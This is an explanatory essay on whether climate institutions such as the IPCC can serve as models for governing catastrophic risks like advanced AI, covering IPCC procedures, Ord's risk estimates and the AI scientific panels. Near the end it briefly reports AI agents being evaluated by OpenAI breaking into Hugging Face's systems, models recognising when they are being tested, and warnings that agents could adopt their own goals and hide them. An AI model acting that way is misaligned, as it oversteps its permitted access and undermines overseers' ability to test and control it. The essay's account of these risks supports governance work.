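# Climate institutions as models for governing other catastrophic risks

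## The climate institutions and why people copy them

Since 1988 governments have built institutions to deal with climate change. A scientific panel reviews the research for them, national laws set long-term targets and provide for independent advisers, firms trade permits to emit greenhouse gases, and countries meet every year under a series of treaties. People who work on other catastrophic risks have taken an interest in all of these. A catastrophic risk threatens harm on a global scale. Examples include a severe pandemic, nuclear war and loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

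That interest has already produced some copies. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of forty experts, held its first meeting in March 2026. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, placed it in the same lineage as the climate panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Many others exist only as proposals. Knowing what problem governments built the originals to solve helps in judging both the copies and the proposals.

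### Why climate change needed new institutions

Much of the carbon dioxide released by burning coal early in the Industrial Revolution is still in the air, and today's emissions will go on changing the climate for generations. The political scientist Thomas Hale calls climate change a "long problem", one whose causes and effects span more than one generation. In *Governing long problems*, an interview with Maertens (2024), Hale explained why politics handles such problems badly.

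Political change often starts with the people whom a problem hurts. Many of the people whom warming will hurt most are too young to vote or not yet born, so others have to guess what they want and argue for it. Hale calls these "shadow interests". He also describes an early action paradox. Action has to come before the effects do, when the harm is uncertain and few voters are thinking about it, which helps opponents of action. Even governments that do act face institutional lag. Laws and organisations have to be hard to change to have any effect over decades, but the problem keeps changing. Hale's example is the UN climate convention, whose members have never updated its 1992 definition of an industrialised country.

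Besides the delay, greenhouse gases are difficult to govern because they come from nearly everything an economy does. *Carbon emissions regulation in the UK* (Diski and Collington, 2024), an Ada Lovelace Institute case study on lessons for AI regulation, attributes 79% of emissions in 2019 to energy, industry, transport and buildings, and the rest to farming, forestry and other land use. No single ministry controls all of these sectors. When Britain tried to meet a voluntary target through ordinary policy in the early 2000s, the environment department could not persuade the departments in charge of transport, industry and buildings to do their part, and by 2003 the plan was off track.

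A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, and the UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol* uses this point to justify letting countries pay for cuts abroad. The UK produces roughly 1% of the world's emissions within its own territory. If it stopped altogether, British people would bear the whole cost and get only a small part of the benefit. The same is true of most other countries, so each has a reason to wait for the others to act.

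One can read the climate institutions as partial answers to these difficulties. A scientific panel reduces the uncertainty that favours delay. A law with targets decades away gives future voters some influence over today's ministers, and a treaty gives each country some assurance that others are acting too. Hale points out that the idea is old. Governments already leave some long-term goals to central banks and courts, which are less exposed to electoral pressure, and governments that want to borrow keep a fairly independent office to estimate the future cost of today's policies.

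### The main steps, 1988 to 2019

| Year | Institution | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Reviews climate research for governments at regular intervals. |
| 1992 | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) | Sets shared aims and a permanent forum, and asks industrialised countries to adopt policies and report on them. |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol (in force 2005) | Binds industrialised countries to individual targets, which add up to an average cut of 5% from 1990 levels over 2008–2012. |
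| 2005 | EU Emissions Trading System | Caps the emissions of polluting industries and lets firms buy and sell permits under the cap. |
| 2008 | UK Climate Change Act | Puts a national target for 2050 into law, originally a cut of at least 80% from 1990 levels, with five-year budgets and an independent advisory committee. |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | Has each country set its own target, report on it and revise it on a fixed cycle. |
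| 2019 | UK net zero target | Replaces the 80% target with a duty to balance, by 2050, whatever the country still emits with removals. |

These steps built on one another. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the new panel in December 1988, it asked for a review of the science and for possible elements of a future climate convention. According to the IPCC, its 1990 report played a decisive role in creating that convention, its 1995 report gave governments material for the Kyoto Protocol, and its fifth assessment provided the scientific input to the Paris Agreement. The IPCC is not a neutral source on its own influence, and the order of the dates cannot show what governments would have done without the reports.

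The origins of the British net zero target are better documented. Under the Paris Agreement, governments asked the IPCC for a special report on warming of 1.5°C. The report, published in 2018, concluded that staying within that limit required net zero emissions by about the middle of the century. The UK's advisory committee, which the 2008 Act had created, then recommended the change, and the government amended the Act in 2019. By 2023, according to Diski and Collington, at least 70 countries had included the aim in their plans and 27 had put it into domestic law. The scientific finding led to a change in British law because a treaty, a committee and a law were already in place, and copying the IPCC alone would leave these out.

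### Existential catastrophe and Ord's estimates

Some of the people who study these institutions most closely are concerned with existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects, and do not think climate change is the greatest danger. Most catastrophes fall far short of existential catastrophe. Covid-19 killed more than 25 million people, according to the figure the philosopher Toby Ord uses in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), but Ord is clear that it was not an existential risk.

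The best-known numerical estimates for such events come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord reprinted them in *Three lines of defence*, written evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry, calling them "rough personal estimates" and warning that other experts would differ. The last column shows which way Ord thought each had moved by February 2024.

| Route to existential catastrophe | Ord's 2020 estimate, next 100 years | Direction by 2024 |
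|---|---|---|
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 | down |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 | mixed |
| Unaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with ours) | about 1 in 10 | mixed |
| All risks together | about 1 in 6 | no new figure |

Ord gave no new numbers in 2024 because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none had changed by that much. The figures are easy to misread because they measure the chance of an unrecoverable disaster and leave out all lesser harm. Nuclear war gets a low number partly because Ord knew of no established scientific pathway from a war with present arsenals to human extinction, but such a war could still kill an enormous number of people. The same caution applies to the number for climate change.

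Ord gives two reasons why climate risk now seems lower. First, emissions no longer seem headed for the worst of the four paths that scientists had sketched, which he credits partly to human efforts to respond. Second, the IPCC narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes the extreme outcomes less probable. Ord notes that only the change in emissions reduced the danger itself, while the narrower range showed that the danger had been smaller than people feared. A scientific panel can improve estimates of the danger, but others have to cut emissions.

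Fodor (2020) argued that Ord "dramatically overestimates" the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by leaving out several critical considerations, but conceded that a short essay could not fully justify a lower estimate. Even if Ord's estimates for both were ten times too high, they would still rank above climate change, at 1 in 100 for AI and 1 in 300 for engineered pandemics.

For someone who accepts this ranking, the main reason to copy climate institutions is the experience behind them, not the size of the climate risk. Governments have run these institutions for more than thirty-five years, long enough to see that some have disappointed, and nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI. If AI really is a hundred times more likely than warming to cause an existential catastrophe, it would be unwise to spend another thirty-five years finding out from scratch which arrangements work.

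Climate change and AI are also similar problems in some ways. The UN's AI panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), which summarises the panel's press release, reports that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to use. This is very close to Hale's early action paradox. His idea of shadow interests also applies, since an existential catastrophe would take away the future of everyone who might have lived. Institutional lag may be worse for AI, because the technology changes faster than the atmosphere does. These similarities are a reason to study the climate institutions, but they do not show whether any of them would work elsewhere.

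### What it means to call an institution a model

"We need an IPCC for AI" sounds like one claim and contains several, any of which can be false while the others are true. It helps to take them apart into four questions:

1. What job does the institution do?
2. What conditions let it do that job?
3. Does the new risk meet those conditions?
4. What evidence is there that the original works, and that a copy would?

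In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) began with eight jobs that international bodies might do for AI, from building agreement about the risks to monitoring compliance, then looked for organisations that already did something similar. For building agreement, they chose the IPCC. The IPCC had relied on a mature science, which helped shield its experts from political pressure by the governments that nominated them. Its latest assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. In 2023, research on the risks of advanced AI was thin, and no comparably strong discipline existed to absorb such pressure. Ho and colleagues still thought it worthwhile to try to build agreement, but they doubted that a body with broad political representation would reach consensus and suggested that looser, faster panels might serve better.

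The question about evidence is the hardest to answer. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and relayed two of their warnings, that history does not show what would have happened otherwise and that a single case is a weak basis for a rule. Both apply to climate institutions. There has been only one IPCC and one Paris Agreement, and researchers cannot compare the world that has them with one that does not. The evidence on national laws is a little better, because France, Germany, Mexico and New Zealand, among others, have adopted features of the British Act, so researchers can compare countries.

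Hatz also argues that an analogy can be useful without supplying a template. It can give people a vocabulary, warn them off an approach that has failed, or make an ambitious proposal thinkable because statesmen once took something similar seriously. These are weaker claims than saying an institution should be copied, and they need less proof. A writer who has shown only that the IPCC is instructive has therefore not yet justified building another one.

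Institutions outside climate also serve as models. Hatz found that nuclear models seem to dominate proposals concerned with global catastrophic risk from AI, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Other writers start from the regulators of aviation, medicines and finance. Several of these institutions monitor countries more closely than the Paris Agreement does. The Kyoto Protocol had a compliance procedure and a system for reviewing and verifying emissions, according to the UNFCCC. But Ho and colleagues put Paris at the least intrusive end of a scale, since countries report on themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, an international standard-setter for finance, monitor whether countries adopt good rules. States refuse flights from places without the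 aviation body's certification. IAEA safeguards are more intrusive still because they include inspections.

Which model suits AI depends a good deal on which part of AI one hopes to govern. Diski and Collington compare AI to emissions because companies are building it into activities across the whole economy, which a regulator designed for one sector would struggle to oversee. Advocates of the nuclear comparison focus on training the most capable systems, which takes large numbers of advanced chips from a supply chain concentrated in a few countries. In their view, chips are somewhat like uranium, a physical input that governments can try to count and control. Unlike uranium, however, chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and controlling them cannot recall a trained model once a developer has released it.

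## How the IPCC writes its reports and how well they have served

People designing panels on other subjects now use the IPCC as a reference point. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) traces the IPCC's influence on bodies for biodiversity and AI, and draws lessons for a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance.

The IPCC does no research of its own. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports from inside the meetings, explains that hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess thousands of published papers. The panel itself is, strictly speaking, 195 governments, which decide to commission a report, agree on what it will cover and settle the wording of its summary.

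### The five parts of the organisation

Hughes and colleagues divide the IPCC into five parts.

| Part | Who belongs to it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 195 member governments | Meets twice a year, commissions reports, elects the bureau, agrees outlines and budgets |
| Bureau | 40 experts, including the chair and the heads of the working groups | Leads the assessment and selects authors |
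| Technical support units | Small teams of 5–10 staff | Coordinate the authors, drafts and deadlines |
| Authors | Hundreds of scientists, whom the IPCC does not pay | Review the literature and write the chapters |
| Secretariat | 15 staff in Geneva | Organises meetings, looks after the money and corresponds with governments |

The IPCC divides the subject among three working groups. The first covers the physical science, the second covers the impacts of warming and how to adapt to them, and the third covers ways to cut emissions, which climate specialists call mitigation. Each group has co-chairs from a developed and a developing country.

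The support units have affected what the reports contain. The developed-country co-chair's government has usually paid for the unit and housed it in that co-chair's institution. Hughes and colleagues found that, as a result, the scientific outlook and contacts of those institutions came to dominate the reports. More recently, developing countries have begun to get support for their own co-chairs.

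### From outline to finished report

A cycle begins when governments elect a new bureau. Experts then meet to draft an outline, and the panel decides whether to go ahead with the report and agrees on its scope, schedule and budget.

Governments, observer organisations and the bureau nominate authors, and the bureau of each working group selects from the nominees. The IPCC's procedures (2013) call for a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of authors with and without IPCC experience. Two coordinating lead authors run each chapter, one from a developed and one from a developing country.

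IPCC authors work mainly from peer-reviewed papers, though IPCC rules allow other material under certain conditions. When more than one scientific view has significant support, the authors have to describe the disagreement. The draft then goes through two rounds of review, first by experts and then by experts and governments. Each round normally lasts about eight weeks. Every chapter has review editors who took no part in writing it. When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' answers, so outsiders can see which objections the authors rejected and why.

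*Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 selected authors. The 234 authors and 14,000 papers that Ho and colleagues mentioned belong to the physical science volume alone. The IPCC counted 78,007 review comments on that volume, 62,418 on the impacts volume and 59,212 on the mitigation volume, or nearly 200,000 in all. Earlier cycles were sometimes shorter, and Hughes and colleagues put the usual length at five to eight years.

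Few ministers will read the thousands of pages in a full report, so the Summary for Policymakers, about thirty pages for each volume, matters most politically. The co-chairs and a small group of authors draft it, and governments comment in writing. Delegates then meet for about five days to approve it line by line, with authors present to explain the science.

Governments "accept" the full chapters rather than approve them line by line, which means they agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced. The cover must state that governments have not approved the report in detail. After acceptance, the authors may make substantive changes to a chapter only to keep it consistent with the summary, and they must list those changes. This rule prevents contradictions, but it also lets a summary that diplomats have negotiated influence the scientific chapters.

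### What the IPCC means by "very likely"

An assessment has to tell governments how sure its authors are, and ordinary words do this badly. One reader may take "likely" to mean a little over even odds and another to mean almost certain. The IPCC therefore gives such words fixed meanings. These are the main ones in the guidance that Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote for its authors in 2010:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
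|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors use a separate scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, to rate how well founded a finding is, based on the quality of the evidence and how far the studies agree. They can use this scale even when they cannot justify a probability. If they cannot agree on a figure or an interpretation, they can set out the alternatives. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, regards this as a way to be honest about disagreement without forcing a consensus.

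The definitions matter when judging the risk of catastrophe. The IPCC's range of 2.5–4°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which Ord found reassuring, is a "likely" range, so it leaves up to one chance in three that the true figure lies outside it. The wider "very likely" range of 2–5°C still leaves up to one chance in ten.

Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's probability terms on members of the public in 24 countries. People tended to read the terms as closer to even odds than the IPCC defines them, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced these misreadings, and a new panel could easily do the same.

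### What line-by-line approval buys and what it costs

The practice developed by trial and error. According to *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes 2024), John Houghton, co-chair of the physical science group, took a 40-page summary to an early approval session against his colleagues' advice. Delegates contested every line, and in places every word. The 40 pages became a technical summary, and governments approved a much shorter text.

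Governments put up with the procedure because it makes the result partly theirs. A delegation that has spent days arguing over a sentence and then agreed to it cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. Buck and colleagues observe that countries do not usually challenge the approved findings in the UN climate negotiations, which also run on consensus. Governments also benefit before the approval stage, since officials have to read a draft and consult other departments to comment on it, and many developing countries cannot afford a scientific assessment of their own. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, defended broad membership by arguing that many countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had played no part.

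The protection has limits. Delegates approved the summary of the special report on 1.5°C in October 2018, but two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. They distanced themselves from it without disputing its findings line by line.

The drawbacks of involving government delegates are easier to see than the benefits. Delegates represent governments with a stake in the climate negotiations, and they act on those interests. Before the session on the 2014 mitigation summary, one government called a statement about developed countries' historical responsibility biased and factually incorrect. Another asked the authors to delete a phrase about the rapid growth of emissions in countries without Kyoto targets. Delegates eventually removed charts of emissions by country income group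 from the summary, but the charts stayed in the full report.

Authors can resist some of this. They judge whether a proposed change still fits the chapters, and a delegate who wants to alter a finding has to argue from the chapters or the rules. But Hughes reports that sentences sometimes still end up "vaguer, more ambiguous or deleted altogether". Authors can object to a false sentence more easily than to a vague one, because a vague sentence rarely contradicts the evidence.

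Countries also have very unequal influence despite their formal equality. Around 120 of the 195 governments attend a typical plenary, and research has repeatedly found that only about 40 take an active part, among them Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia. Sessions often overrun, and delegates whose travel the IPCC pays for sometimes have to leave before the end. Fourteen countries supplied 60% of the summary authors in the fifth and sixth assessments, and the United States, Germany and the UK together supplied about a third.

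Some of the IPCC veterans and researchers whom Hughes and colleagues consulted doubted that a new panel needs line-by-line approval. They thought governments might feel enough ownership if they approved the outline and reviewed the drafts, with the authors deciding the final text. Nobody has tested this on climate change, so the advantage of the full procedure over the lighter one remains a matter of judgement. The authority a report gains from government approval matters most when a treaty body will use the text, and much less when no negotiation will draw on it.

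### Does the panel understate extreme risks?

If diplomats weaken the summaries and scientists prefer to be cautious, the reports might understate the worst outcomes. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, looked for this pattern by comparing past projections with what happened next. They drew mostly on other researchers' comparisons and a few case studies.

Sea level is one of the clearest examples. Satellites measured a rise of about 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's central projection had been below 2 mm. In its 2007 report, the panel projected a rise of 18–59 cm by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because it thought the published research was too limited to support a number. A reader who missed this qualification would have taken 59 cm as close to the worst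 case.

Brysse and colleagues also found overpredictions, but fewer of them. They called the tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and traced it to scientific norms such as restraint and moderation. Hughes and colleagues point to the consensus rule as another pressure, because it obliges people to accommodate every strongly held objection. If Brysse and colleagues are right about the cause, removing the delegates would not stop the understatement, because scientists are already being cautious when they write. But the cases Brysse and colleagues studied were not a random sample, so they show that understatement has happened but not how often.

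In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Jehn and colleagues used text mining to count how often IPCC reports mentioned different levels of warming, and compared the counts with estimates of how probable each level was. Warming of 3°C or more was mentioned less often than its probability would suggest. In a second paper (2022), they found that the reports' focus had shifted over time towards warming of 2°C and below.

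This kind of count is rough because it can miss a passage that discusses a high-emissions scenario without giving a temperature. Some of the shift also came about because governments adopted the 1.5°C goal in Paris and asked the IPCC to study it. Hughes notes that scientists had paid little attention to 1.5°C before then. The request prompted new research, which then filled the reports. If governments asked a panel to study extreme outcomes, it could draw research towards them in the same way.

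In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had neglected catastrophic outcomes, including mass deaths and the collapse of societies, and called for an IPCC special report on the subject. As an illustration, they noted that about 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. In a scenario with high emissions and high population growth, that number reaches about two billion by 2070.

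Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied that the scenario was implausible and that climate researchers had overused extreme scenarios for years. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks were still neglected and plausible enough to deserve study. Both sides have a point because they are partly discussing different things. Many papers model very high emissions, but far fewer examine what would happen if emissions were moderate and the climate turned out to be unusually sensitive, or if droughts, crop failures and wars made one another worse, and those questions remain even if the highest emissions path is less likely.

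The panel has moved some way towards its critics. Its 2021 summary warned that a sea level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, because scientists understand ice sheets poorly. The panel included this figure despite having low confidence in it, whereas its 2007 projections had left out rapid changes in ice flow. Governments have not commissioned the special report that Kemp and colleagues asked for.

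### The charge of exaggeration and conformity

By contrast, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets and light regulation, accuses the panel of overstating climate risk and enforcing conformity among scientists.

The IPCC has occasionally exaggerated. Its 2007 volume on impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. This claim was badly mistaken and came from outside the peer-reviewed literature, but it passed both rounds of review. After the error was discovered, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked an association of science academies to examine the panel's procedures, and the IPCC later adopted a formal protocol for correcting mistakes. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency checked the volume's main regional conclusions in 2010 and found no errors that undermined them, though it noted that the summaries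 concentrated on harmful effects.

Critics can also point to the heavy use of high-emissions scenarios and to the newest climate models, some of which warm faster than other evidence supports. The sixth assessment considered the likelihood of the highest-emissions scenario to be low, and it used historical observations and other evidence to correct for the models that warm too fast.

Global temperature is the most direct test of the IPCC's projections. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, several of them from IPCC reports, with the warming that followed. Ten agreed with observations, and 14 did once the researchers accounted for differences between assumed and actual emissions. The IPCC's 1990 report projected somewhat too much warming, but the record as a whole shows little sign of systematic exaggeration. The panel has projected average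 temperature fairly well. Its worst underestimates are of ice loss and sea level rise, which are harder to model and matter more to anyone interested in extremes.

Conformity is harder to test, because nobody can count the objections that scientists kept to themselves. The rules discourage it by requiring authors to report well-supported disagreements and by letting critics look up how authors answered any review comment. But a junior author may still not feel free to contradict a famous one, and Hughes and colleagues found that institution and publication record affect how much influence an author has in a chapter team. The think tank and Brysse's group may well be describing the same pressure to agree. They differ over which way it biases the reports, and the sea level record fits Brysse's answer better.

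### The seventh assessment and its missing timetable

The current cycle began in 2023. At a session in early 2025 that overran by more than 30 hours, governments agreed on the outlines of the three main volumes and opened author nominations, but could not decide when the volumes would appear, according to IISD's *IPCC agrees working group report outlines, no decision on delivery timeline*. Setting a schedule used to be routine, but by October 2026 governments had failed six times in a row to agree on one.

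The dispute is over whether all three volumes should be ready for the second global stocktake, a five-yearly review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement, which ends in late 2028. Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want them to be. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among those resisting. They argue that more time would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of review and let more countries take part. The last argument has some force, since few governments manage to take an active part now. Delay would also leave the stocktake without the latest findings on damage and on emissions cuts, which suits any country that would like less pressure.

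Delegates in Addis Ababa in October narrowed the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

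The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even the fastest options would deliver only the first volume before then. The other two volumes could still reach ministers before the closing summit. The bureau chose the authors only in August 2025, so options 1 and 4 would leave little more than three years for the whole job.

The Addis Ababa meeting ended without a decision on the timetable or the budget. Each decision had held up the other, because countries objected to spending plans that seemed to favour a particular schedule. Without a budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it had, and the IPCC was heading for a partial shutdown at the end of the year, months after the United States had announced it was leaving.

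Governments met again online in early December and agreed a partial budget for 2027, which La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* puts at $11.7 million. Jim Skea, the chair, called it a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's December *Q&A* (2026). More than 30 African countries had warned that poor internet connections and unreliable electricity would make it hard for them to take part online, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, thought the IPCC's cheerful press release "misleading" because work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

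Governments have put off deciding the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. According to Carbon Brief's October *Q&A* (2026), Skea had warned that all three volumes could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. They have missed that deadline. The scientists are already drafting, but the governments' part of the process has stalled. Decisions require consensus, so a handful of governments can hold up the rest.

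## Scientific panels on AI

Two international groups of scientists now review AI research for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which began at a summit in Britain in 2023. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. People often compare them with the IPCC, but the experts in both groups decide what goes into their reports, and governments do not approve the text.

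### The proposals that came first

In 2018, the UN University, the UN's research and teaching arm, published a call for an intergovernmental panel on AI. The idea gained much more support after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

In October 2023, a few days before the British summit, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) suggested a body inspired by the IPCC, through which independent experts would report regularly on what AI could do, where it was heading and how dangerous it was. The paper's seven authors included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

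Their panel would have differed from the IPCC by keeping its distance from politics, dealing only with safety and security, and developing its own measures of progress where none existed. The IPCC only reviews existing research. The panel would also have protected companies' trade secrets so that they would be willing to share detailed information. This protection deserves careful scrutiny because Amodei's own company would have been among the panel's main subjects. But getting companies to share such information is a real difficulty, and neither of the existing panels has solved it.

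The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on the subject in July 2024. In the resulting paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that no single body could both win governments' acceptance of its findings and keep up with the newest AI systems. To win acceptance, a panel has to involve many governments and cover what they care about, which often means the benefits of AI as much as its dangers. That makes it slow and gives its members more to argue about. Keeping up with the newest systems requires speed and technical depth, which are harder to achieve when diplomats are involved.

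They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments deeply involved, as in the IPCC. Another organisation would publish a narrower one, at least once a year, on the risks of advanced AI, and independent academics would control the text. They considered three hosts for the second report: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council. None was ideal. The OECD, for instance, had the most experience, but its members are mostly wealthy countries and it would have struggled to include China as an equal.

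Pouget and colleagues also warned the UN against producing its own report led purely by scientists. They feared that it would pay too little attention to the risks of advanced AI and still lack the authority that comes from involving governments. The UN later created something very close to what they had warned against.

### The International AI Safety Report

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. With the support of 28 countries and the European Union, it commissioned a review of the science and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. Bengio's team has published two full editions, an interim report and two shorter updates.

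| Date | Publication |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report, for a summit in Seoul |
| January 2025 | First full edition, for a summit in Paris |
| October 2025 | First Key Update, on new capabilities and what they mean for several risks |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update, on managing risks and on technical safeguards |
| February 2026 | Second full edition, for a summit in India |

More than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies, and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

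The government nominees can comment on the science, but neither they nor their governments can change the text. The writers consider each comment and use it "where appropriate". A government does not endorse the findings by nominating an adviser. Nominees could record a dissent in the interim report, and Ireland's did, complaining that the tone was too negative.

The 2026 edition lists advisory panel nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries include Brazil, China, France, India, Japan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the UK. The United States had a representative for the first edition but is not on the 2026 list. Britain still does much of the practical work through its AI Security Institute, which provides the secretariat jointly with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Pouget and colleagues criticised the original arrangement because the UK alone had set the procedures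 and most of the participating countries were rich.

The second International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because the new UN panel would cover broader concerns, and concentrated on risks from the most capable systems. It also used forecasts and scenarios for 2030, ranging from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration if AI begins to speed up AI research. For readers interested in catastrophic risk, a range of scenarios is probably more useful than a single forecast. The IPCC has most often been criticized for neglecting unlikely but severe outcomes, and a panel that considers only the most likely future could easily repeat the mistake.

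One finding was that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Another was that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Safety tests had also become less trustworthy, because models more often recognised that someone was testing them.

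### The UN panel

In September 2024 a group of experts advising the UN called for a scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Later that month, governments promised to create one in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. They then spent most of a year negotiating the panel's design.

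Tony Oweke, who took part for the developing countries, describes the main dispute in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. His bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping the technology companies at a distance. Governments also distrusted the UN's agencies, which compete for money and for control of digital policy. They did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, though that office now coordinates it.

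The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so the resolution does not explain how the panel should settle its working methods. Member governments decide the IPCC's working methods.

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation regarded the panel as UN overreach. China, Russia and most of America's allies voted in favour.

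The members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, although the US government opposed the panel. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel must publish an annual report and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting where governments discuss policy. It can also issue short thematic briefs at any time.

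The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about catastrophe, because the panel cannot assess, for example, how AI might affect decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also considers misuse of chemical and biological technology involving armed forces to be outside its remit.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after first meeting. The report covers seven subjects, from health and education to security and human rights. The panel found that AI was improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it, and that there were no reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel could not determine how AI would affect employment overall,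 how far AI raised the chance of a deliberately caused pandemic, or whether the more than 40 types of governance instrument already in use did much good.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), explains that researchers had long expected loss of control to require three things: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. It says that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, but it was more worried that current training methods could lead agents to adopt their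 own goals and hide what they were doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that uncertainty about the future was not evidence that people would stay in control.

### How the two bodies differ from the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author selection | Governments, observer organisations and the bureau nominate; the bureau selects | A chair leads a team of independent writers; governments nominate only advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 experts and the General Assembly appoints them |
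| Government approval | Line by line for the summary; governments accept the full chapters | None; government nominees may comment | None; the UN does not review the findings either |
| Frequency | A full assessment every five to eight years, with special reports in between | Roughly yearly, with two shorter updates in 2025 | Yearly, with thematic briefs as needed |
| Sources | Mainly peer-reviewed papers | Published research, including work without peer review | Existing research, including preprints and company documents |
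| Power to recommend policy | None | None | None |

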